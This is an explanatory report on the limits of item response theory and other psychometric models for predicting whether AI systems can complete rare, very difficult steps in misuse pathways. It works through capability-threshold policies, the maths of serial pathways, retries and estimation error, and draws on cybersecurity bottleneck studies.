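# Rare, narrow and very difficult tasks as a limit on psychometric models of AI risk

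## Ability scales for AI systems and the risk judgments they are asked to support

Psychometric models use statistics to infer a test-taker's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Psychologists and testing organizations developed them for people, and adaptive standardized exams still use them. AI researchers now apply them to language models, treating the AI system as the test-taker and benchmark questions as the exam. A fitted psychometric model places systems and questions on one scale and uses their positions to estimate the chance that a given system will solve a given question, even one it has not been tested on.

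Suppose a developer has tested a new system on several thousand ordinary questions in biology, programming and general reasoning. The developer also has an account of how someone might misuse the system to cause mass casualties, in which success depends on one specialized and very difficult step. No test has covered that step, perhaps because a realistic test would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Someone must still judge the risk before release. Whether they can use the ability estimated from the ordinary questions to predict the chance of success on that step is an open question.

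### The item response model

An item is one test question or task, which evaluators score as solved or not solved. Ability, written θ, is the unobserved quantity that the model infers from a system's successes. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a system has an even chance of solving it, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises with ability around that point. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models that connect these quantities. The version that matters most here is the two-parameter logistic model:

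P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose a system has ability θ = 2 and every item has discrimination a = 1. The system succeeds 88% of the time on items of difficulty b = 0, 50% of the time on items of difficulty 2, and about 5% of the time on items of difficulty 5. If P is the probability of success, the logarithm of the odds of success, or logit, is ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b), which is linear in ability.

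*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) cites Georg Rasch (1960) for the simplest model in the family, which gives all items the same discrimination, and Frederic Lord (1980) for the version that lets discrimination vary. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits both, along with a three-parameter version that adds a floor on the probability of success to account for lucky guesses. With four answer options and a floor of 25%, the 5% in the example becomes about 29%. Lucky guesses are much less likely on an open-ended practical task, so the floor matters mainly when the ordinary items are multiple choice.

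As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a plain accuracy score treats all questions equally, and so mixes questions that nearly every system gets right with questions that separate strong systems from weak ones. Under the two-parameter model, a success on a highly discriminating item counts for more, so two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, take this as a sign that "capability" means something different under each method.

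A two-parameter item response model of N systems and M items has N + 2M parameters to estimate from the table of successes and failures: one ability per system, and a difficulty and a discrimination per item (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response as the correct answer, estimates abilities on the prior assumption that they follow a standard normal distribution, so θ = 2 is two standard deviations above the average. An item that no system has attempted has no results in the table, so its difficulty has to come from another source, such as an expert's guess or a rating of what the task demands.

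Factor models do a related job for whole tests. The one-factor model writes a system's score on a test as

x = λg + s

where g is the general factor, the single ability that all the tests share, λ is the test's loading on it, and s is the part specific to that test. If x and g both have a variance of 1, the specific variance is 1 − λ². A test with a loading of 0.9, which most people would call very high, still leaves 19% of the differences between systems to s.

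The obvious difference from IRT is that x is a score on a straight line, while P is the chance of solving one item and stays between 0 and 1. The term s matters more for risk, and the two-parameter model above has no equivalent. That model treats whatever θ does not explain as chance, independent from one item to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* explains informally that two items vary together only because stronger respondents do better on both. Analysts can give an IRT model several abilities, as Jo and Wilson do, but each added ability needs items that measure it.

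### Capability thresholds and the demand for predictions

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has committed to act. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a stated capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

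The risk judgments concern very large harms and, in some cases, very rare skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a system crosses when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. The threshold concerns work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, and few items in an ordinary benchmark are nearly that difficult.

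Threshold policies need more than a score, which describes a system that evaluators have already tested on tasks they have already built. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, defining each as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause the harm. Because full assessments happen only at intervals, Google also sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model that might cross the real threshold before the next assessment. In Europe, the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

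General scores already influence which models are tested more closely. Google partly uses general capability benchmarks to decide whether to repeat the full assessment when it updates a model. A report from the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, recommends something similar for regulators, with the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations reserved for models above a set capability level. This is a modest use of a general scale, since a high score only triggers more testing, but it still assumes that a model with an ordinary general score has no exceptional dangerous skill.

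Direct testing is also difficult, which makes prediction more attractive. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

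Developers act on partial evidence. OpenAI later said that it had outlined new safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching its High threshold for biology. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, partly because of this evidence and partly because of a separate security incident. Such decisions create demand for an inexpensive score that is available before slower trials finish.

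### The case for psychometric evaluation

The idea of measuring machines this way is older than the thresholds. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València and a senior research fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argued for treating natural and artificial minds together in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. He, Loe, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and other colleagues later proposed a metric of generality for both.

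*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made the first full case for bringing psychometrics to general-purpose AI. It argued that users give such systems tasks that no tester foresaw, so no list of task scores can cover them all. It proposed measuring constructs instead, which are unobserved traits, such as spatial reasoning, that underlie performance on many tasks. Evaluators would identify the constructs by theory or factor analysis, measure them with suitable items and IRT, and then check that the measurements were reliable and predicted outcomes people care about.

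Wang and colleagues' boldest example was a medical assistant. They wrote that if a system did excellently on the constructs such an assistant needs, one could "confidently predict" its performance even in medical practices that do not yet exist. Predicting performance on an untested dangerous step from ordinary test items relies on the same inference, and they had little evidence for it. Their evidence of predictive power came from people, for instance studies in which cognitive ability and self-esteem predicted school grades. For AI, they had a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks. It showed that three factors could summarize performance on those tasks, but predicting performance on quite different tasks is harder. They also warned against applying human tests to machines, since a change as trivial as reversing the order of questions can alter a language model's answers.

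Safety was more central to the next two papers. In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (submitted in 2023, published in January 2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues argued that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The group included researchers from both the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They defined predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. In their illustration, six self-driving systems each complete 62.5% of journeys. One system's failures depend so closely on how winding the road is that a logistic curve in that single variable predicts them well, while two others fail in patterns that no simple function captures. A passenger can use the first system safely by avoiding winding roads. With the two unpredictable systems, the passenger has only the average success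 rate, which doesn't help in choosing a route.

Zhou and colleagues measure predictability by an average over the situations a system will meet, using for example the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. An average works well for a delivery robot but much less well for a rare critical step. Suppose the step makes up one item in 10,000, and a predictor gives it a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. This error adds only about 0.00002 to the average Brier score, too little to notice, even though the predicted chance of success on the decisive step is ten times too low.

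*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that the purpose of evaluating a system is to predict how it will behave outside the test. A success rate is a poor predictor because it depends on which instances the tester chose. The size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve, by contrast, should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard mazes changes. Burden adds that the number of samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary, so testing everything is infeasible. However, evaluators must show that a construct predicts later performance in the real setting as well as in the laboratory. That evidence is hardest to get for the rarest and most dangerous tasks.

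By 2025 the field had split into groups that rarely used one another's methods. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms. One is construct-oriented work, which includes psychometrics. Another is "evals", the safety tests that developers use to look for dangerous capabilities, typically by searching for the worst case with adversarial tasks. Fitting an ability scale and then using it for a threshold decision applies a construct-oriented method to a worst-case question. Some people who fit these models would hesitate to use them this way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* describes their main use as explanation, such as showing which items are hard and where each system lies on the scale, rather than prediction.

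### What the inference assumes

An analyst who uses results on thousands of ordinary items to predict success on the untested step has to assume that the step lies on the same scale. Whatever makes the step hard must be more of what makes the ordinary items hard, so that a system with higher θ is also more likely to complete it. There are reasons to doubt this even for ordinary benchmarks. Because language models can differ systematically in which items are easier for them, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* adds to the Rasch model a two-dimensional map of systems and items, on which the distance between a system and an item changes the chance of success. Jo and Wilson go further and argue that current AI systems systematically violate the assumption that deviations from the model are random, because phrasing, settings and context shift performance in patterned ways. A general scale may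 still be useful, but it can be right about most items and wrong about one specialized step, and thousands of results on the ordinary items would not reveal the error.

The analyst also has to assume that the fitted curve holds where there are few data or none. Even if the step belongs on the scale, its predicted probability depends on the values supplied for its discrimination and difficulty. In the earlier example, a step three units above the system's ability had a 5% chance of success. With discrimination 2 instead of 1, the chance is 0.25%, and with discrimination 0.5 it is 18%. If discrimination stays at 1 but the step's difficulty is 4 instead of 5, the chance is 12%. All of these figures assume that the curve is still logistic that far from the system's ability.

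Discrimination is hard to estimate precisely even for items with many responses. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters* notes that calibrating items on tens or hundreds of language models can be much less precise than calibrating them on large samples of people. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its language models into two groups and fitted each group separately. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one group kept only 28% and 38% of that discrimination in the other. Priors that pulled extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Some of the loss was expected, because selecting the highest estimates favors items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. For a step that no system has attempted, there are no responses to estimate from, so both discrimination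 and difficulty have to be guessed.

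## Why a few hard steps can decide whether a misuse pathway succeeds

A pathway is the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a given harm. In a serial pathway every step has to succeed, so the chance of completing the whole is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step once all the earlier steps have succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They point out that it is the chain rule of probability, so the steps need not be independent. An analyst who measures each step separately and multiplies the results is assuming independence.

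Psychometricians have a version of the formula for exam questions that students solve in stages. In this sequential model, which *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) credits to Tutz (1990), one ability θ applies to every stage, but each stage has its own difficulty for people who have passed the earlier ones. An analyst who applies θ from ordinary test items to a pathway is in effect using this model.

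### The sensitivity of a pathway to ability

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln P = Σ ln pᵢ. Under the two-parameter logistic model, the chance of completing a step rises with ability at the rate dp/dθ = ap(1 − p). Dividing by p gives d ln p/dθ = a(1 − p), and adding up the steps gives

d ln P/dθ = Σ aᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A step that nearly always fails adds almost its full discrimination to the sum, while one that nearly always succeeds adds almost nothing because its 1 − p is close to zero. If a hard step has a discrimination of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the chance of completing it by nearly e, or about 2.7, while the step remains hard.

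Suppose a pathway has four steps that each succeed 95% of the time and one that succeeds 2% of the time. The pathway succeeds 0.95⁴ × 0.02, or 1.6%, of the time. If all discriminations equal 1, the hard step contributes 0.98 to the sensitivity and each easy step contributes 0.05, so the hard step supplies 83% of the total of 1.18. Making all four easy steps certain would raise the pathway's chance of success only to 2%, while making the hard step certain would raise it to 81%. The hard step is a critical step, meaning its low chance of success largely determines whether the pathway succeeds.

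Suppose the analyst's estimate for the hard step is off by one logit in either direction, which is not a large error when the step's difficulty has to be guessed. The pathway's chance of success could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.3%, a sevenfold range. The same error on an easy step would give a range of only 1.5% to 1.7%.

In 1969 Birnbaum introduced a related engineering measure, which defines a component's importance as the rate at which the whole system's reliability changes with that component's reliability. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) gives the example of three components in series with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. Their importances are 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94, so the weakest component matters only slightly more than the others. A series system has a critical step only when the steps' chances of success are very unequal, as they are in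 the five-step pathway. There, one extra percentage point on the hard step adds 0.81 points to the pathway's chance of success, while one extra point on an easy step adds 0.017.

The product also implies that excellence at one step cannot make up for failure at another. Some psychometric models apply the same idea to the skills that a single item requires. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 1,040 planning problems and compared statistical models that add abilities together with ones that multiply a separate chance of success for each skill. Multiplying two skills gave better predictions of held-out answers than using a single ability, reducing the average prediction loss from 0.357 to 0.325. Allowing two skills to compensate for each other barely helped, with a loss of 0.353. Larger language models were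 better at judging the immediate effects of an action, but hardly better at working out which states and goals are reachable. The largest had only 27 billion parameters, so stronger systems may not share this weakness.

Fitting an additive model where the skills really multiply can make an AI system with one exceptional skill look less exceptional than it is. Earlier simulations had found that the average error is small, but that test-takers who are strong in one skill and weak in another receive much too low an estimate of their stronger skill. In *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025) explain that the additive model assumes the strong skill will make up for the weak one, and lowers its estimate of the strong skill when this does not happen. This underestimate matters for misuse because a human partner might supply the skill the AI system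 lacks.

### Pathways limited by length

A pathway can also be unlikely to succeed even if it has no critical step. A chain of 32 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. Anterola and colleagues' main indicator of cyber capability, a simulated attack on a corporate network, also has 32 steps. If all the discriminations equal 1, the example chain's sensitivity is 32 × 0.1 = 3.2, nearly three times that of the five-step pathway, and each step contributes 1/32 of it.

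| Error in the estimate | Five steps, one at 2% | 32 steps at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| One logit on the hardest step (or any one step of the long chain) | 0.6% to 4.3% | 2.9% to 3.7% |
| One logit on every step | 0.4% to 4.9% | 0.02% to 28% |

A general ability score works better for the 32-step chain than for the five-step pathway. The chain's steps are of ordinary difficulty, so ordinary test items provide plenty of relevant data, and unrelated errors on single steps tend to cancel out. An error in θ is much more harmful because it shifts all 32 steps in the same direction. In the five-step pathway, if the difficulty of the hard step were a guess, most of the uncertainty would remain even if θ were known perfectly.

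It is hard to tell from existing data on long tasks which kind of pathway is more common. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under his model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that the chance of failing per minute fell as tasks went on for every AI model he examined.

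Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that such curves cannot distinguish slips that accumulate steadily from tasks that differ in how hard their steps are. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and some tasks are harder per minute than others, the success rates for the whole collection can follow the same declining pattern. An analyst has to examine the steps of a particular pathway to find out whether one of them is critical.

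### Multiplying estimates from separate tests

Evaluators usually test steps one at a time or in short sequences, but a step can become harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next calculation. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the chain had 24 steps, but in 72% (573 of 800) when the same steps began a 48-step chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so its size probably depends on the task.

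Errors can also lead to further errors, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In a manual review of AI agents' failures on three benchmarks, between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning.

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can be much more likely to complete a long task than one that doesn't. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistakes are repaired, the chance of completing every step falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But the same paper cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors.

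A product of estimates can be far from an observed result. Anterola and colleagues' estimates for the separate phases of an attack multiply to 8.4%, or about one success in ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest system they discuss, completed the simulated network attack in six of ten. The comparison is imperfect because the phase estimates come from a ransomware scenario and the simulation has a different objective.

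### Retries, alternative routes and human help

An actor who fails at a hard step may be able to try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 2% per try, fifty tries give about a 64% chance of at least one success, which would raise the five-step pathway's chance of success from 1.6% to 52%. A step that is very likely to fail on a single attempt may therefore hardly be an obstacle to someone who can easily repeat it.

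The actor must be able to tell which attempt worked. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) first derives its results on repeated attempts for a perfect verifier, which always recognizes a correct answer. A programmer can often come close to this by running the code. But if each attempt at a step has a 2% chance of success and the result becomes visible only at the end of the pathway, an actor who makes fifty attempts has to carry all fifty candidates forward or choose one blindly, with a 2% chance of being right. The actor may also get only a few attempts if each one takes weeks, uses scarce materials or alerts the authorities. Five attempts at 2% each have less than a 10% chance of producing even one success.

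Independence is the condition that a forecast from test scores is most likely to violate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed repeated runs of 26 AI systems on software tasks. A model that predicted success from task length and treated all runs as independent implied that in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, every run would succeed or every run would fail. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks of the same length differ in ways that make a given system succeed or fail almost every time, and repeating an attempt does not change those features of the task.

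The "2%" in a forecast may be the system's real success rate on this step, or an average over many possible steps that look alike to the analyst. Suppose one in five such steps has a 10% chance of success per try and the others have none. The average is still 2%, but fifty tries produce a success only 20% of the time. Such variation always makes retries less useful than the average suggests.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar effect when Pythia language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. The average across problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had extremely low success rates and remained unsolved after many attempts.

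Alternative routes raise the chance of success in much the same way. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of getting past an obstacle by at least one of two independent routes as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If the actor in the five-step example can also get past the hard step by a second route with a 10% chance of success, the pathway succeeds 9.6% of the time instead of 1.6%. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) shows that the least reliable component matters most when components are in series, while the most reliable matters most when they are alternatives. An analyst who studies only the hardest route can therefore estimate its difficulty accurately but misjudge the pathway, because the step that matters is the hardest one that no easier route avoids.

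Human help can spare the AI system a critical step. If the actor recruits someone who completes the hard step 60% of the time, the pathway's chance of success rises to 49%. The system then handles only steps it nearly always completes, and the sensitivity to its ability falls from 1.18 to 0.2. A skilled team that lacks one specialist may instead need the system only for the hard step. Uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success that comes from access to an AI system, therefore depends on what the actor can already do. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents risk models that attribute uplift to individual steps of an attack.

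### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

The most detailed public attempt to find the hard parts of real pathways is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and databases of past incidents. They selected seven representative types of attack based on how common they were, how much damage they could do and how much AI was likely to help, then divided each attack into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final objective.

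To find the main obstacles, the team chose thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onward and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert took two attacks and estimated ranges for the days of work and direct expenses that each phase would require from a median-skilled Google security expert working without AI. Seven attacks had two assessors, and the other six had one assessor and a second expert who gave feedback. The team converted the working time into money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

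Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. A single case can shift the dollar averages a lot. Including the 2020 SolarWinds attack raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

The team then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. It solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities. They added that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected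 phases where AI showed considerable promise, such as gathering information, evading detection and keeping access to a system. The scores are now out of date, but this criticism does not depend on them.

In this analysis, a bottleneck is an expensive phase, whether or not it often fails. A step that usually fails is also expensive if an actor can keep paying for new attempts. A step with a 2% chance of success takes fifty tries on average, so if every try at every step cost the same, the hard step in the five-step example would account for 92% of the expected cost. If money cannot buy another attempt, a low chance of success does not add to the cost in this way. A phase can also be expensive because it is long and laborious, even though it is almost sure to work. The distinction affects how much AI can contribute. Eliminating a phase that takes 36% of the cost reduces the cost of attempting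 an attack by a factor of about 1.6, while raising a critical step's chance of success from 2% to 95% makes the pathway almost 50 times more likely to succeed.

The choice of cases also limits what the survey can show about critical steps. The experts estimated the cost of repeating attacks that people had already carried out, so the sample excludes attacks that nobody has managed to complete, perhaps because everyone who tried failed at the same step. A new AI capability could matter most for those attacks.

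### Three meanings of "rare"

People who describe a dangerous step as rare may mean that evaluators seldom test it, that other tasks seldom need it, or that those who attempt it seldom succeed. Only a low chance of success makes a step critical. The 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's set were difficult for the model, but the team tested it on them and reported the results. An untested step, on the other hand, may be easy. A lack of tests creates uncertainty about p, and the five-step example shows how much that uncertainty matters when p is low.

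A skill that almost no ordinary task requires barely affects a benchmark's average score, but if a misuse pathway requires it, the pathway's overall chance of success is multiplied by the chance of completing that step. Testing more ordinary tasks would not change this. Evaluators would have to test for the skill deliberately, and if few people have it, they may also struggle to find anyone who can write the questions or judge the answers.

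## How little ordinary test items reveal about the hardest ones

An analyst learns most about a system's ability from items that the system might either solve or fail. When a system solves an item that it was almost certain to solve, the result hardly changes the estimate. Psychometricians express this as test information, a measure of how precisely a set of items locates ability at a given point on the scale. Under the two-parameter model it is

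I(θ) = Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the system's chance of solving item i. The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, when the system has an even chance, and falls toward zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the information.

### Systems far above the items

Suppose a test has 100 items, all with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. For a system with ability 0, each item contributes 0.25 to the test's information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.20 logits. A system with ability 4 solves each item 98.2% of the time. Each item contributes only about 0.018, so the information falls to 1.8 and the standard error rises to 0.75. Adding ten items with difficulty 4 would cut the standard error to about 0.48. The same improvement would take about 140 more items with difficulty 0.

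The table applies these errors to a hard step with discrimination 1 and difficulty 6. The assumption that the analyst knows both values exactly is generous. A system with ability 4 completes this step 12% of the time.

| Test | Standard error at θ = 4 | Predicted chance on the step, one standard error either side |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items at difficulty 0 | 0.75 | 6% to 22% |
| The same, plus 10 items at difficulty 4 | 0.48 | 8% to 18% |
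| 1,400 items at difficulty 0 | 0.20 | 10% to 14% |

The last row is weaker support for testing on thousands of ordinary questions than it appears to be, because the ability estimate depends heavily on a few failures. The system fails only 1.8% of the ordinary items. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of them, the failure rate rises to 2.8% and the estimated ability drops from 4 to about 3.55. That error is more than twice the standard error in the last row, and adding more items of the same quality would not reduce it. The estimate also assumes that the curve is logistic at its upper end, where the items provide little evidence of its shape.

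Leading AI systems are often in this position. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, cite the poor separation of top models as one reason to doubt current benchmarks. In the extreme case, a system solves every item. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model did this on ExploitBench, a benchmark for cybersecurity agents. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability (the value that makes the observed results most probable) is then infinite. On the 100-item test, a system with ability 4 would get a perfect score about one time in six, and a system with ability 5 about half the time. A perfect score therefore sets a rough lower limit on ability but no upper limit.

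### Tasks that no system has solved

Even an exact ability estimate would leave the step's difficulty unknown. To apply the information formula to difficulty, the analyst sums its terms over the systems that attempted an item instead of over the items. A difficulty estimate is therefore precise when many systems with a moderate chance of success have attempted the item.

Popular benchmarks can meet this condition. *MMLU* is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to every question. Difficulties estimated separately from two random groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992. That correlation is across all questions and could be lower among the hardest, but with so many results the analyst's prior assumptions hardly affect the difficulty estimates.

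A realistic test of a dangerous step might have results from only twenty systems. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is 0.98²⁰, or about two-thirds. When all twenty fail, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the step's difficulty is infinite, because a higher difficulty always fits the failures better. Any finite estimate comes from the prior, the distribution of difficulties that the analyst assumed before seeing the results.

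Suppose all twenty systems have ability 0, the item has discrimination 1, and the analyst assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution centered on 0. The most probable difficulty after twenty failures depends heavily on how widely the analyst assumed difficulties to vary:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 11% |
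| 2 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2% |

All three rows use the same results. On a benchmark with thousands of items, an analyst can choose the prior from the spread of the other items' difficulties. This is sensible if the dangerous step resembles those items, but the step is a concern because it is unusually difficult.

An analyst can instead calculate an upper limit without assuming a prior. If twenty equally able systems each fail once, their success rate could still be as high as about 14% (a one-sided 95% bound). In the five-step pathway, where the four easy steps each succeed 95% of the time, the pathway's chance of success could then be anywhere from zero to 11%. Lowering the limit on the hard step to 2% would take 149 attempts, all failures.

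The limit also applies only to the systems that took the test. If the next system is two logits more able and the item has discrimination 1, the 14% limit rises to 54%. A new system could therefore succeed more often than not, even if older systems have a long record of failures.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that IRT cannot predict performance on untested items. Even when an item has been tested, failures by every system give only a lower limit on its difficulty. Analysts often discard such items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, kept 5,067 of its 5,255 items after removing those with no answers or with the same result for every model. Removing items that every model failed is reasonable for comparing models, since those items do not separate them,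 but it discards the items most relevant to estimating the chance of a first success.

### Unsolved tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 250 defensive tasks. The researchers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and the agents had to find and repair them with no hint of what or where they were. Each agent attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts and solved 79% of the tasks at least once.

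The researchers fitted a Rasch model, which placed 66 of the 250 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent had less than a 50% chance of solving each one. When they refitted the model to 300 resampled versions of the data, the 95% interval for this count ran from 48 to 78. The count was therefore quite uncertain, even though the 50% point is the easiest point on the curve to locate. The count also does not distinguish a task that the agent solves 40% of the time from one that it solves 0.4% of the time, which is the distinction that matters most for a critical step.

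Twenty of the tasks remained unsolved after the agents had made 44 attempts at each. If the agents were equally able and all attempts were independent, the success rate on such a task would be at most about 7%, again with 95% confidence. The strongest agent's four failures alone are consistent with a success rate of up to 53%.

The much tighter limit comes from treating the other agents' failures as evidence about the strongest agent. This is only partly justified, because the agents found different tasks hard. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and failed to solve 17 that GPT-6 Astra did. Weaker agents' failures are also less informative, because those agents would probably have failed even on tasks the strongest agent could solve.

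These tasks are defensive, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that defense is harder than attack because an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to fix them all. Their difficulties therefore can't be applied to attacks, though estimating difficulty from only eleven agents would be a problem there too.

### Scales fitted to small groups of systems

Errors in an item's discrimination have a large effect on its calculated information because the formula squares discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the top AdvBench items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in a second group of models, or 68% with priors. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of the fitted value, its information at its own difficulty is only about 8% of what the analyst calculates. A test with only such items would have a standard error about 3.6 times as large as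 the analyst thought, or about 1.5 times as large at 68%.

According to the study, the unregularized estimates are so unstable because an item can divide the observed models perfectly, with every stronger model succeeding and every weaker one failing. The fit then keeps improving as the curve approaches a vertical step, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Perfect divisions are more likely when few models take the test. The researchers therefore used priors on discrimination and on a parameter that combines it with difficulty, and they recommend this as standard practice.

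These figures come from tests of safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. A hard item in the study is one on which few models behave safely, so its difficulty doesn't directly indicate whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. The study does show that estimates of discrimination can be unstable even with up to 192 models, far more than usually take a long, expensive test of dangerous capabilities. Assuming equal discrimination, as the Rasch model does, gave a significantly worse fit on all eight of the study's benchmarks. With eleven agents, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues would have had great trouble estimating a separate discrimination for each of 250 tasks.

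In a simulation, researchers choose the true values, so they can measure how far estimates are from them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulation conditions with item properties and ability distributions derived from six language-model benchmarks. They generated results under three common IRT models and compared four estimation methods. Classical methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks, while methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates of item properties when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

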